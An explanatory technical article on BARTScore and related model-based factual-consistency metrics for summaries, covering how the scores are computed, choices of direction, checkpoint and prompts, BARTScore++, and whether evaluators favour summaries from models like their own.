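# BARTScore and other model-based factuality metrics for summaries, and whether they favour models like their own

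## What a factuality metric measures and what two models can share

BARTScore is an automatic metric for machine-generated text. It scores a summary based on the probability that BART, a language model Facebook researchers introduced in 2019, assigns to the summary's words when given the source document. Yuan, Neubig and Liu (2021) designed the metric to cover several kinds of text and several kinds of quality. One of its main uses is to measure factual consistency, which means whether the document supports everything the summary states.

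BART is also a good summariser, so a researcher who ranks ten systems with BARTScore may well have BART among them, along with models of similar design and training. Ito, van Deemter and Suzuki (2025), in *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, classify this as "peer evaluation", since one text generator scores another. The generator is the model that wrote the summary, and the evaluator is the model inside the metric. An evaluator has a self-bias if it scores its own summaries higher than their quality warrants, and a family bias if it also favours summaries by its close relatives. Both definitions depend on what "quality" and "relatives" mean, so those terms need to be defined first.

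### Four qualities of a summary

In *SummEval*, Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020) had people rate summaries of news articles from 1 to 5 on four qualities. Consistency means factual consistency, which requires the source (the document being summarised) to entail every statement in the summary. Relevance is how well the summary selects important content, fluency is the quality of its individual sentences, and coherence is how well those sentences form an organised whole.

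Summaries of one of their articles show that fluency and consistency can differ widely. In the article, a guard at Buckingham Palace slipped on a manhole cover while a tourist filmed him. One system wrote a smooth summary in which the incident was "caught on a manhole cover", and three experts gave it an average of 4.7 for fluency and 2.0 for consistency. Another system's summary, which included the phrase "caught on camera camera camera", got 1.7 for fluency and 5.0 for consistency.

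Untrained raters blur these distinctions. Crowd workers gave the same two summaries 3.4 and 3.2 for consistency, as though stuttering were a factual error, and over the whole collection Fabbri and colleagues found almost no correlation between crowd and expert scores. *Beyond N-Grams* (2025), a study of summarisation in many languages, also reports near-zero agreement among annotators working with the four qualities. How well a metric matches human judgments of consistency can therefore depend on who the raters were.

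Consistency is also different from truth. *BART* (Lewis, Liu and colleagues, 2019) includes a model-written summary that attributes some research on Fijian coral reefs to "a study in the journal Science". The source does not support the attribution, so the summary is inconsistent even if the study did appear there. Another summary says that the power company PG&E's customers are in California, which the model had to infer. Lewis and colleagues count this as correct use of background knowledge, but a strict annotator would mark it as unsupported.

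How a summary is made affects how much room it has for such errors. See, Liu and Manning (2017), in *Get To The Point*, distinguish extractive methods, which assemble a summary from passages of the source, from abstractive ones, which may use new words and phrases. Copying whole sentences keeps grammar and facts mostly intact. Rewording allows paraphrase and generalisation but can introduce serious errors. In one article, Nigeria's new president was confident of thwarting criminals, but a baseline abstractive model's summary said he was confident of being able to "destabilize nigeria's economy". In SummEval, the four extractive methods average between 4.97 and 4.99 for consistency, while the abstractive systems range from 3.27 to 4.96.

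### How a language model assigns probability

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. To generate text, a program picks a token from that distribution, appends it and repeats. To score a text that already exists, the program feeds the text through the model and reads off the probability of each token that actually comes next. For a summary *y* of *m* tokens and a source *x*, the probability of the whole summary is the product of these steps:

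$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{m} p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

Here $y_{<t}$ stands for the summary's tokens before position *t*. If the three tokens of a summary have probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, their product is 0.09. The product of many probabilities soon becomes too small to handle easily, so in practice people add the natural logarithms instead. In this example they are −0.69, −1.61 and −0.11, which add up to −2.41. A log-probability is at most zero, and it is more negative for less expected tokens. BARTScore combines these log-probabilities.

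The probabilities come from training, which usually has two stages. Pretraining uses a very large body of text without human labels and a task made from the text itself, such as filling in missing words. Fine-tuning then trains the model on a smaller set of examples of one task. For summarisation, the examples are documents paired with human-written summaries, and training adjusts the model's weights (its internal numbers) to raise the log-probability of each correct next token in the summary. A set of weights saved after training is called a checkpoint.

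The relevant models are all transformers, neural networks in which each token's representation draws on a weighted mix of the others. Many summarisers have an encoder-decoder design. The encoder processes the whole source at once, so each token's representation can depend on words both before and after it. The decoder produces the summary from left to right, using the encoder's output and the summary so far at each step. A decoder-only model has a single stack of layers and treats the source and summary as one continuous text.

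### The models and the news data

BART is an encoder-decoder model pretrained to restore damaged text. Lewis and colleagues masked 30% of the tokens in each document, shuffled its sentences, and trained the model to reproduce the original. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues, 2019) introduced T5, an encoder-decoder model from Google that was pretrained to fill in missing spans of text and released in five sizes from 60 million to 11 billion parameters. In *PEGASUS*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2019) used a pretraining task closer to summarising. They removed whole important sentences from a document and trained an encoder-decoder to write them from the remaining text. OpenAI's GPT models are decoder-only, and even the early GPT-2 could summarise without fine-tuning if the user put "TL;DR:" after the document.

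Two news datasets supply much of the fine-tuning data and most of the test data. CNN/DailyMail has about 312,000 articles, averaging 781 tokens. Each is paired with a summary of three or four sentences, made by joining the bullet points that the publisher printed alongside the article. *Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!* (Narayan, Cohen and Lapata, 2018) introduced XSum, which has 226,711 BBC articles with one-sentence summaries of about 23 words. XSum's summaries are much more abstractive. About 83% of their two-word sequences do not occur in the source, compared with about 54% for CNN and for the Daily Mail. Each XSum summary is the article's own introductory sentence, which is removed from the source, so any fact that appeared only in that sentence is missing from the source. A model fine-tuned on such pairs can learn to add details that its source lacks.

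Reference-based metrics compare a generated summary with the reference summary, the human-written one that comes with the article, while reference-free metrics compare it with the source article alone. Reference-free metrics suit factual consistency, which is defined by the relation between the source and the summary. References are also not especially consistent with their sources. In SummEval, the CNN/DailyMail references average 4.47 for consistency, well below BART's 4.94, partly because many contain links and teasers for other stories.

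### How researchers test a metric

Researchers judge a metric by how well its scores correlate with human ratings of the same summaries. Three correlation coefficients are in common use, and all run from −1 to 1. Pearson's measures how closely the two lists of scores follow a straight line. Spearman's does the same for ranks, ignoring the size of the gaps between scores. Kendall's tau is the number of pairs of items that the two lists put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. If people rate three systems 1, 2 and 3 and a metric gives them −3.0, −2.9 and −1.0, Spearman's and Kendall's coefficients are both 1 because the order is the same, while Pearson's is 0.89 because the gaps between the metric's scores are uneven.

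It matters a good deal what goes into the lists. Bhandari, Gour and colleagues (2020), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation in Text Summarization*, set out the two standard choices. Let $s_{ij}$ be the summary of document *i* by system *j*, with *n* documents and *J* systems, let *m* be the metric, *h* the human score, and *K* any of the coefficients. Then

$$K_{\text{summary}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} K\big([m(s_{i1}),\dots,m(s_{iJ})],\,[h(s_{i1}),\dots,h(s_{iJ})]\big)$$

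$$K_{\text{system}} = K\big([\bar m_1,\dots,\bar m_J],\,[\bar h_1,\dots,\bar h_J]\big)$$

where a bar marks a system's average over all the documents. The summary-level figure reflects whether the metric can order different systems' summaries of one document. The system-level figure reflects whether it can order the systems, which is what a leaderboard needs. Researchers usually compute it only on the few documents that people have rated. Deutsch, Dror and Roth, in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, propose running the metric on the full test set, as users do in practice, and show that this gives a more precise estimate.

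SummEval is one of two collections of human ratings that recur in work on BARTScore. It covers 16 systems on 100 CNN/DailyMail articles, and three experts and five crowd workers rated each summary. Its consistency scores cluster near the top of the scale. Twelve of the system outputs average above 4.8, and BART and T5 differ by 0.01, so a rank correlation on consistency depends partly on differences that no reader would notice. Systems that copy longer passages from the source also tend to get higher consistency scores from the experts. The average length of the copied passages has a system-level Kendall correlation of 0.65 with those scores, higher than all but two of the metrics that Fabbri and colleagues tried.

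REALSumm, the collection of Bhandari and colleagues, also uses 100 CNN/DailyMail articles but covers more systems (25, of which 14 are abstractive and 11 extractive). It measures how much of the reference summary's content a system's summary conveys. The researchers broke each reference summary into short single-fact statements, about ten on average, and crowd workers marked which ones they could infer from the system's summary. In the paper's example, a BART summary of a football match conveys 7 of 13 statements. This scheme does not penalize invented claims, so a high correlation on REALSumm is evidence that a metric tracks content coverage but very little evidence that it tracks factual consistency.

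A good correlation also does not automatically carry over to new systems. Bhandari and colleagues found that MoverScore, which compares word representations from a neural network, was among the best metrics on older datasets. On the newer REALSumm dataset, simply counting shared two-word sequences worked better.

A metric can have an excellent system-level correlation with human judgements and still be quite biased for or against one model or a small family of models. Sixteen systems, for example, make 120 pairs. If a metric orders them exactly as people do, except that it lifts one system from eighth place to third, only five pairs are wrong and Kendall's tau is still 0.92.

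### What an evaluator and a generator can have in common

A model family is a set of models released as variants of one design and one pretraining recipe. BART-base, with six encoder and six decoder layers, and BART-large, with twelve of each, belong to one family, and the five sizes of T5 form another. A family is only one of the things an evaluator and a generator may share, and it helps to distinguish four cases.

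| What they share | Example | What may still differ |
|---|---|---|
| The same checkpoint | BART-large fine-tuned on CNN/DailyMail writes the summaries and scores them | Nothing in the weights |
| The same family at another size | BART-large scores summaries from BART-base | Number of parameters, fine-tuning data |
| The same fine-tuning data | BART scores summaries from PEGASUS, both fine-tuned on CNN/DailyMail | Pretraining exercise, pretraining text, size |
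| Only the broad architecture | BART fine-tuned on CNN/DailyMail scores summaries from T5 fine-tuned on other data | Nearly everything except the encoder-decoder design |

The case in the first row is common. One of the main variants of BARTScore uses a CNN/DailyMail checkpoint that Yuan and colleagues took ready-made from a public library, and anyone can download the same file to generate summaries.

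Two models often share several things at once. Nearly all the systems in SummEval were trained on CNN/DailyMail, so an evaluator built by fine-tuning BART on that dataset shares fine-tuning data with nearly every system it ranks. That overlap cannot by itself explain why BART in particular ranks high or low. The overlap is easy to miss with T5, because Raffel and colleagues mixed labelled tasks into the pretraining of their final models, and CNN/DailyMail was among the tasks they worked with. Even a T5 checkpoint that nobody has fine-tuned for summarising has most likely been trained on the dataset. Models from different families can also overlap. One version of PEGASUS was pretrained on the same web text as T5, and BART splits text into tokens the way GPT-2 does.

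Test data can also hide any preference a metric has for models like its own. QAGS is a set of summaries that people have marked for factual consistency, and every summary in its XSum portion comes from BART fine-tuned on XSum. A correlation computed on that portion can show whether BARTScore separates BART's accurate summaries from its inaccurate ones, but not whether it favours BART over another model, because the data includes no other model.

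A model can therefore share an evaluator's architecture without belonging to the same family. BART, T5 and PEGASUS are all encoder-decoder transformers, and *A Survey on Neural Abstractive Summarization Methods and Factual Consistency of Summarization* (2022) describes PEGASUS as having the same architecture as BART. One way to test for family bias is to check whether a BART evaluator favours BART's summaries over T5's by more than their quality warrants. If it does, the encoder-decoder design cannot be the reason, since both models have it. The cause would have to be something that differs between the families, such as the pretraining task or the training text. Testing for a bias towards the architecture itself would require comparing encoder-decoder models with decoder-only models like GPT, keeping size and training data as equal as possible.

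## Computing BARTScore step by step

To compute a BARTScore, you need a BART checkpoint, a source document and a summary that already exists. BART writes nothing during the procedure. A program feeds it the two texts and records how probable each token of the summary was:

1. BART's tokeniser splits the source and the summary into tokens and adds a marker at the start and end of each text.
2. The encoder processes the source.
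3. The decoder goes through the summary and computes a probability distribution for the next token at each position.
4. The program looks up the probability of the token that actually comes next and takes its natural logarithm. It discards the rest of the distribution.
5. The program averages these log-probabilities over the summary.

The decoder always continues from the summary's real tokens, even where some other token was far more probable. Researchers call this teacher forcing, though *TRUE* (2022), a comparison of factual consistency metrics, uses the term force-decoding. Because the program has every token from the outset, it can compute all positions in one pass, which makes the metric fast. *DiffScore* (Lai, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports about 0.01 seconds per text on a single A100 graphics processor.

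Teacher forcing also affects how errors add up. Suppose a mayor resigned on a Monday, but a summary says she resigned "on Friday, the last working day of the week". The decoder scores the later words with "Friday" already in its context. Those words may score well because they fit "Friday", even though they make the error worse.

### The formula and the average

Yuan and colleagues define the score of a text *y* given a text *x* as a weighted sum:

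$$\text{BARTScore}(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{m} \omega_t \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x, \theta)$$

θ is the checkpoint's weights, *m* is the number of tokens in *y*, and $\omega_t$ is the importance of token *t*. For factual consistency, *x* is the source and *y* the summary. Other choices of *x* and *y* turn the same formula into a reference-based metric. The formula isn't specific to BART. Yuan and colleagues also tried T5 and PEGASUS as evaluators on translation data, but saw no improvement.

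BARTScore gives every token the same weight. The BARTScore paper first tried three alternatives, but none did better. One left out stop words (very common words such as "the" and "on"). Another used inverse document frequency, which gives more weight to words that occur in few documents. The last weighted each token by its prior probability.

With equal weights, the score is a sum if $\omega_t = 1$ and an average if $\omega_t = 1/m$. The general formula allows either, and later papers differ. Lai and colleagues give a sum, while *How Far are We from Robust Long Abstractive Summarization?* (2022) gives an average. The code that Yuan and colleagues published computes an average. In *bart_score.py*, it adds up the negative log-probabilities of the summary's tokens, divides by the number of tokens and flips the sign.

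A few other details matter when reimplementing the code. To process several summaries together, it pads the shorter ones with extra tokens, but leaves the padding out of both the sum and the count. It counts the start and end markers, so the total for a five-token sentence is divided by seven. It also switches the model to evaluation mode, which turns off the random elements of training, so the same pair of texts gets the same score each time, apart from tiny rounding differences.

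### A worked example

Suppose the source reports that the mayor resigned on Monday, and the summary reads "The mayor resigned on Monday". The probabilities below are invented, and the example leaves out the two markers.

| Token | Probability | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0.9 | −0.105 |
| mayor | 0.8 | −0.223 |
| resigned | 0.6 | −0.511 |
| on | 0.7 | −0.357 |
| Monday | 0.5 | −0.693 |

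The log-probabilities add up to −1.889, and dividing by five gives a score of −0.378. Suppose the summary ends in "Friday" instead, to which BART gives a probability of only 0.02. The logarithm of 0.02 is −3.912, so the sum falls to −5.108 and the score to −1.022. Raising *e* to the power of the score gives the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is 0.685 for the true sentence and 0.360 for the false one.

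The choice between sum and average matters when summaries differ in length. Suppose the true summary continues with four more words, "after a council vote", which the source supports and which each have a probability of 0.8. The sum worsens from −1.889 to −2.782 because every extra token adds a negative number, while the average improves from −0.378 to −0.309 because the new tokens are easier to predict than the old ones. Using the sum by mistake therefore favours systems that write short summaries.

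The average has its own weakness, since predictable filler raises it. In *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2022) damaged human-written texts in controlled ways and checked whether the scores fell. Every variant of BARTScore failed the test with repetitive text, likely because once a phrase has occurred a few times, a language model gives a high probability to another repeat, which raises the average.

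Several variants, including the one that scores a summary against its source, also failed when He and colleagues cut off the end of the summary. Cutting removes terms from the sum but also reduces the divisor, so the average falls only if the missing tokens were easier to predict than the rest. Neither kind of damage necessarily makes a summary false, but a good score doesn't guarantee that the summary is complete or readable.

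### How one false word gets diluted

Replacing "Monday" with "Friday" lowers the summed log-probability by 3.219. This lowers the score by 0.644 in a five-token sentence but by only about 0.080 in a 40-token summary, because the drop is averaged over eight times as many tokens.

Suppose a 40-token summary has no false words but is worded a little unusually, so that eleven of its tokens have a probability of 0.6 where a more conventional choice would have had 0.8. Each of these tokens lowers the total log-probability by 0.288. Together they lower it by 3.164, which reduces the score by about 0.079, almost the same reduction as the false weekday causes. With a twelfth such token, the reduction is 0.086 and the accurate summary ranks below the inaccurate one.

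The problem is worse when comparing the scores of whole systems. A system that puts a false weekday into one summary in ten, but is otherwise conventional, would lose about 0.008 from its average score over the test set. A system that makes no errors but uses one slightly unusual word per summary, with a probability of 0.6 instead of 0.8, would lose about 0.007. The two would be very hard to tell apart on a leaderboard, although most readers would much prefer the second.

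Counting only content words does not break the tie if the unusual wording is also in those words. In the mayor example, averaging over "mayor", "resigned" and the weekday would widen the gap between the true and the false sentence from 0.644 to 1.073, but the penalty for the unusual wording would grow by the same factor. This may be part of why leaving out stop words did not help Yuan and colleagues.

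*Factual Consistency Evaluation for Text Summarization via Counterfactual Estimation* (2021) presents a metric that also uses BART's probabilities with teacher forcing, but keeps only key tokens, which it finds by their part of speech. It then compares the probabilities of these tokens with and without parts of the source masked. A harmless but unusual word should be penalised less, because it is improbable in both cases.

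### What a score can and cannot be compared with

BARTScore averages log-probabilities, so its scores are negative and have no lower limit. A score of −0.4 is better than one of −1.0, which is easy to get backwards when sorting a table.

There is also no natural cut-off below which a summary counts as inconsistent. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) describes an attempt to find one for a related task, judging whether 900 generated answers were correct by comparing them with reference answers. A fixed grid of thresholds from 0 to 1 did not work, so the researchers tried every midpoint between neighbouring scores. Even the best cut-off in hindsight agreed only moderately with the human labels, with a kappa coefficient (0 is chance, 1 is perfect agreement) of 0.335 when BART scored the answer given the reference and 0.411 when it scored the reference given the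 answer.

Some researchers rescale the scores to make them easier to read. The *TRUE* comparison normalises all metrics to between 0 and 1. *Improving LLM-Powered EDA Assistants with RAFT* (2025), a paper on assistants for chip-design software, calls the raw scores difficult to explain. It divides the reference's score given itself by the answer's score given the reference, and states that the result lies between 0 and 1. It usually does, but if the reference scores −0.3 given itself and a very predictable answer scores −0.2, the ratio is 1.5. A rescaled score of 0.7 does not mean that 70% of the statements are correct, or that the summary has a 70% chance of being correct.

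Scores from different checkpoints are not comparable either, since θ is part of the formula. A checkpoint that spreads its probability more widely might give "Monday" 0.3 instead of 0.5, and the same true sentence would then score −0.480 instead of −0.378. Checkpoints from different model families may also split the text into different tokens, so their scores would be averages over different units. Scores can be compared safely only when the summaries are of the same documents and were scored by one checkpoint with identical settings.

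### Why the probability of a summary might track its accuracy

Yuan and colleagues reason that a model can easily generate a good text from its source or reference. The human-written summaries in the fine-tuning data mostly agree with their documents. Training on them should therefore teach the model to give "Monday" a high probability and "Friday" a low one when the source mentions Monday.

They also argued, on more technical grounds, that BERTScore wastes part of its model's training. BERTScore compares the words of two texts through their representations inside a BERT model, but it does not use the model's output layer, which turns a representation into a probability for each token in the vocabulary. Pretraining adjusts this layer, whose only purpose is to predict text, along with the rest of the model. BARTScore keeps its model's output layer and uses the model for a task close to the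 one it was trained on, with no additional parameters or human ratings. Prism, an earlier metric built on a paraphrasing model, had already scored text by its probability.

There is evidence that low probability and factual error go together. *How Far are We from Robust Long Abstractive Summarization?* found BARTScore to be the strongest of the factuality metrics it compared, and interprets this as a sign that summarisers give lower probabilities to text that contains errors. It also cites earlier work on short documents, in which low-probability tokens were more often absent from the source and more often wrong. The link is therefore partly due to new wording, which good paraphrases also contain.

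What BARTScore measures directly is how expected a text is, and a text can be expected for two reasons. The logarithm of its probability splits into two parts:

$$\log p(y \mid x) = \log p(y) + \big[\log p(y \mid x) - \log p(y)\big]$$

The first term measures how ordinary the summary is as English, and the bracket measures how much the source adds. Lai and colleagues measured both with altered SummEval summaries. Fluent summaries that had nothing to do with the source scored −3.97 without the source and −4.23 with it, so the source contributed −0.26. Relevant summaries in broken English scored −5.28 without the source and −3.01 with it, a contribution of +2.27. BARTScore therefore scored the relevant summaries higher despite their poor English. But a wholly irrelevant summary is much easier to detect than a wrong weekday, and the fluency term is still part of every score.

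A token's log-probability can be a poor guide to whether the token is correct. In *Toward Human-Like Evaluation for Natural Language Generation with Error Analysis*, Lu, Ding and colleagues (2022) give BART's log-probabilities for a translation whose reference reads "Mike goes to the bookstore with my friend on Thursday". In a partly corrected version, the wrong day, "Friday", has a log-probability of −4.51, and the correct name, "Mike", is almost as low at −4.44. "Mike" is the first word, and a sentence can begin in many ways.

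Lai and colleagues see this as a general flaw of left-to-right scoring, because early tokens have less context than later ones. Their own metric hides random parts of the summary and scores the hidden tokens from the words on both sides. Its Spearman correlation on SummEval consistency is 0.486, compared with 0.384 for BARTScore. The change of method probably doesn't explain all of this difference, because their evaluator has 8 billion parameters and BART-large has about 400 million. When they used another model of the same kind, with 7 billion parameters, the results were only about as good as BARTScore's.

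The opposite mistake, giving a false statement a high probability, is harder to spot. The BART summary that credited the coral-reef research to the journal Science is probably an example. The checkpoint generated those words, so it must have assigned them a fairly high probability, and it would be unlikely to give them a low score as an evaluator.

### BARTScore++: giving errors more weight

Lu, Ding and colleagues (2023) propose BARTScore++, which tries to separate serious errors from small imperfections. They based it on MQM, a scheme in which human raters mark each error in a translation as major or minor, and the two kinds carry different weights. BARTScore++ uses BART instead of human raters to find the errors.

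After filtering out texts that are too garbled to repair, the program finds the token with the lowest probability. It takes the ten tokens to which BART gives the highest probability at that position and tries insertions, substitutions and a deletion. It keeps the edit that gives the best BARTScore, then repeats the process until the score stops improving or it reaches a fixed number of rounds. In one example, the hypothesis is "Jerry goes to bookstore happily", and the reference has Mike going to the bookstore. The program replaces "Jerry" (−15.16) with "Mike", then deletes "happily" (−14.42), but does not add the missing "the".

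Let $y^*$ be the corrected text, *r* the reference text (for summaries this can be the source), and $B(y, r)$ the ordinary BARTScore of *y* given *r*. Lu and colleagues define two distances and combine them:

$$D_{\text{exp}} = B(y^*, r) - B(y, r), \qquad D_{\text{imp}} = B(r, r) - B(y^*, r)$$

$$\text{BARTScore++} = -(\omega_{\text{exp}} D_{\text{exp}} + \omega_{\text{imp}} D_{\text{imp}})$$

$D_{\text{exp}}$ is the penalty for the explicit errors, which the program corrected, and $D_{\text{imp}}$ is the penalty for the implicit ones that remain. The two weights add up to 1, so only their ratio, $\lambda = \omega_{\text{exp}}/\omega_{\text{imp}}$, has to be chosen. In the 40-token example, suppose the program corrects the false weekday and leaves the eleven unusual words alone. At λ = 1 the weekday and the eleven words are still tied. At λ = 2 the weekday's penalty is 0.054 and the eleven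 words' is 0.026, so the factual error counts for more, as it should.

In one real example, λ determines which of two translations scores higher. A Chinese sentence reports the opening ceremony of an airport in Beijing. One system wrote "commissioning ceremony", and another wrote "delivery ceremony", which human raters judged to be worse. BARTScore gave the second translation the better score, −1.374 compared with −1.543 for the first. BARTScore++ reverses the order, with −0.334 for the second and −0.306 for the first, figures that correspond to λ = 1.7. Based on the distances that Lu and colleagues report, λ has to be above roughly 1.5 for the better translation to score higher.

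For factual consistency they chose much lower values: 0.75 on SummEval, 0.85 on Rank19, 0.90 on the XSum part of QAGS and 1.00 on its CNN/DailyMail part. Explicit errors never count for more than implicit ones there, which is odd for a metric with this purpose. At λ = 1 the corrected text even cancels out of the formula:

$$\text{BARTScore++} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[B(r, r) - B(y, r)\big]$$

Only the ordinary BARTScore remains, halved and shifted by the reference text's score given itself. The correlation on the CNN/DailyMail part of QAGS still rises slightly, from 0.735 to 0.740, but according to this formula, the error correction cannot be the reason.

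The other gains on consistency are just as small. The correlation rises from 0.381 to 0.385 on SummEval and from 0.184 to 0.193 on the XSum part of QAGS. Rank19 has 373 source sentences, each with one correct and one incorrect summary sentence, and the share of pairs in the right order rises from 83.65% to 84.18%, a difference of two pairs. Some of these gains could come from tuning a separate λ for each dataset.

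The correction step also relies on BART's probabilities to identify errors. In another translation, the program rightly changed "recognized" to "admitted", but it also changed "extremely unfair" to "hopelessly unfair" only because the reference used that word. A harmless paraphrase can thus count as an explicit error. Conversely, because the program looks for improbable tokens, it may never try to correct a false statement to which BART assigns a high probability.

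## Choosing the direction, the checkpoint and the input length

BARTScore users must choose which text to score and which to supply as input, which checkpoint to use, and how to handle sources that are too long for BART. Two people who score the same summaries with different settings can rank the systems differently.

### Which text to score

Yuan and colleagues describe four directions:

| Direction | Text scored | Text given | What they used it for |
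|---|---|---|---|
| Source to summary ("faithfulness") | Summary | Source | Factual consistency, coherence, fluency |
| Reference to summary ("precision") | Summary | Reference | Only as part of the F score |
| Summary to reference ("recall") | Reference | Summary | Content coverage on REALSumm |
| Mean of precision and recall ("F score") | Both in turn | Both in turn | Translations and text generated from data |

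Factual consistency should be scored from source to summary, because only this direction scores the summary's words against the source. Suppose a summary correctly reports that the mayor resigned, then adds that she is moving to Spain, which isn't in the article. In the recall direction, the score is an average over the words of the reference, so the invented words have no term of their own. The precision direction penalises them, but it also penalises a true detail if the reference omits it.

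Recent papers use the name BARTScore for several of these directions and for others. *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the log-probability of generating the source from the summary, and treats a higher score as better faithfulness. This is the reverse of the direction Yuan and colleagues called faithfulness, and it makes the score much less sensitive to errors. In the earlier example, a false weekday lowered the score of a 40-token summary by 0.080. If the same drop in log-probability falls on the word "Monday" in an 800-token article instead, the average changes by only 0.004. A summary would score better in this direction mainly by containing more of the article. The description may be a mistake that isn't in the code, but a reader cannot tell from the scores.

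Santra, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Mask-to-Correct+*, also score the longer text given the shorter one. Their system corrects false claims, and they compute the probability of the evidence given the corrected claim to estimate how well the evidence supports it. One correction reads "A U.S. state is Arizona", and the evidence places Arizona in the southwestern region of the United States. The evidence fully supports the correction, but the score is still lower because the correction does little to help BART predict the word "southwestern".

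*Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues, 2026) uses BARTScore in the recall direction to measure how similar summaries of film reviews are to a reference. It also has a large language model rate, from 1 to 10, how well the reviews support each summary. When Llama 3.1 8B wrote its summaries by way of intermediate questions about the reviews, it got 2.46 for support and a BARTScore of −3.44. When the same model only had to put into words opinions that a separate procedure had already combined, its support rating rose to 8.31, but its BARTScore fell to −4.15. Using this BARTScore as a measure of factual consistency would therefore mean choosing the method whose summaries were rated as less well supported.

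Scores computed in the same direction can be labelled as measures of different qualities. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson, 2026) scores the summary given the source, but lists BARTScore as a check on coherence and uses other metrics for factuality. That is defensible, since Yuan and colleagues used this direction for both qualities, but readers can't tell from the score alone which quality it is meant to measure.

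Rescaling also makes scores harder to compare. *Improving LLM-Powered EDA Assistants with RAFT* reports its rescaled scores as percentages, and its best system gets a BARTScore "F1" of 44.59 on questions from real engineers. The rescaling uses the reference's score given itself. Without that score, readers cannot convert 44.59 back into a log-probability or compare it with the −4.15 above. A figure labelled only "BARTScore" in a results table is therefore almost impossible to interpret.

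### Which checkpoint to use

Yuan and colleagues compared three checkpoints on factual consistency, all in the source-to-summary direction. The first is BART with only its pretraining, the second is BART fine-tuned on CNN/DailyMail, and the third is that fine-tuned model trained further on 30,000 pairs from ParaBank2, a large collection of paraphrases.

| Checkpoint | Rank19 (accuracy) | QAGS, CNN/DailyMail part (Pearson) | QAGS, XSum part (Pearson) | SummEval consistency (Spearman) |
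|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain BART | 0.684 | 0.661 | 0.009 | 0.311 |
| Fine-tuned on CNN/DailyMail | 0.836 | 0.735 | 0.184 | 0.382 |
| Then trained on paraphrases | 0.788 | 0.680 | 0.074 | 0.401 |

Fine-tuning on summaries helped on every dataset. On Rank19, where guessing would order about half the pairs correctly, plain BART ordered 255 of 373 correctly and the CNN/DailyMail checkpoint 312, one fewer than the human baseline. This is likely because plain BART learned in pretraining to restore whole documents. Given an intact article, it probably assigns high probability to the article's own words in their original order, so its scores are a poor measure of a text that leaves most of them out.

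The paraphrase training then lost 18 of the 57 pairs that fine-tuning had gained. Yuan and colleagues consider this reasonable, because a summary isn't normally a paraphrase of its document. A paraphrase has to convey everything in the original, so a model trained on paraphrases learns to assign lower probability to text that omits some of the input. A good summary of a long article omits most of it, so its score can fall even when its statements are true. Results on translation fit this explanation. A translation should mean the same thing as its reference, and paraphrase training raised the average Kendall correlation on translation from 0.317 to 0.331.

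SummEval is the exception, with a small rise from 0.382 to 0.401. Many SummEval summaries stay close to the wording of source sentences, which may make a paraphrase model a better fit there. But the rise is much smaller than the losses elsewhere, so the CNN/DailyMail checkpoint is the better default for news.

But it is a weak default for XSum, where even the best correlation is only 0.184. An evaluator fine-tuned on XSum would fit the style of the summaries better, but it may score short summaries higher just because they are short. An XSum-tuned BART also generated the summaries in this part of QAGS, so the evaluator would be scoring the output of a model nearly identical to itself.

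The fine-tuning data can matter more than the model family. In the translation experiments, plain T5-base did better than plain BART on six of seven language pairs, but BART fine-tuned on CNN/DailyMail did at least as well as every version of T5 on all seven. The same fine-tuning improved PEGASUS on all seven pairs but hardly changed T5-base's results, perhaps because T5's pretraining had already included summarisation data. Comparing a fine-tuned evaluator from one family with a plain one from another would therefore give little evidence about the families.

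### Whether to add prompts

A prompt here is a short phrase, such as "in short", that the program puts in front of the summary before scoring it. Yuan and colleagues collected 70 phrases for the source-to-summary direction by looking up synonyms of "in summary", including some unlikely openings such as "Bringing up the rear". They scored each summary with every phrase and averaged the results, so this variant needs 70 times as many scores.

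Adding prompts to the CNN/DailyMail checkpoint made it worse at judging factual consistency. Its accuracy on Rank19 fell from 0.836 to 0.796, and its correlations on the two parts of QAGS fell from 0.735 to 0.719 and from 0.184 to 0.094. Yuan and colleagues found that nearly all individual prompts improved agreement on relevance and content coverage, but only a few improved it on factual consistency.

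They don't explain the difference, but it may come from what the two tasks measure. "In short" signals that a condensed version follows, which may raise the probability of the article's main points and so help measure relevance. But the phrase gives no information about factual details, such as whether the mayor resigned on Monday or Friday. The CNN/DailyMail checkpoint also learned from summaries that rarely begin this way, so the phrase may make its probabilities less reliable.

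Prompts also improve relevance by less than the reported gain of 0.055 on SummEval. That figure matches the difference between the prompted CNN/DailyMail checkpoint, which had a correlation of 0.368, and the paraphrase-trained checkpoint, which had 0.313. The CNN/DailyMail checkpoint already reached 0.356 without prompts, so adding them raised its correlation by 0.012.

Adding a prompt also makes the score depend on summary length, because the published formula includes the prompt's tokens in the average. Suppose a three-token prompt has a total log-probability of −6, and two summaries of 10 and 40 tokens both average −0.5 per token. With the prompt, the short summary scores −0.846 and the long one −0.605.

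### Fine-tuning on the same kind of document

News checkpoints may be a poor choice for research papers or government reports. *How Far are We from Robust Long Abstractive Summarization?* tested this with 204 summaries of arXiv research papers and 204 summaries of reports by the US Government Accountability Office (the GovReport dataset). Three annotators judged whether each sentence was consistent with the source, and a summary's human score was its share of consistent sentences. The table gives the Pearson correlation between these scores and BARTScore with different fine-tuning data.

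| Evaluator fine-tuned on | Summaries of research papers | Summaries of government reports |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (plain BART) | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| arXiv (research papers) | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| PubMed (biomedical papers) | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| GovReport (government reports) | 0.31 | 0.51 |
| BookSum (books) | 0.31 | 0.36 |

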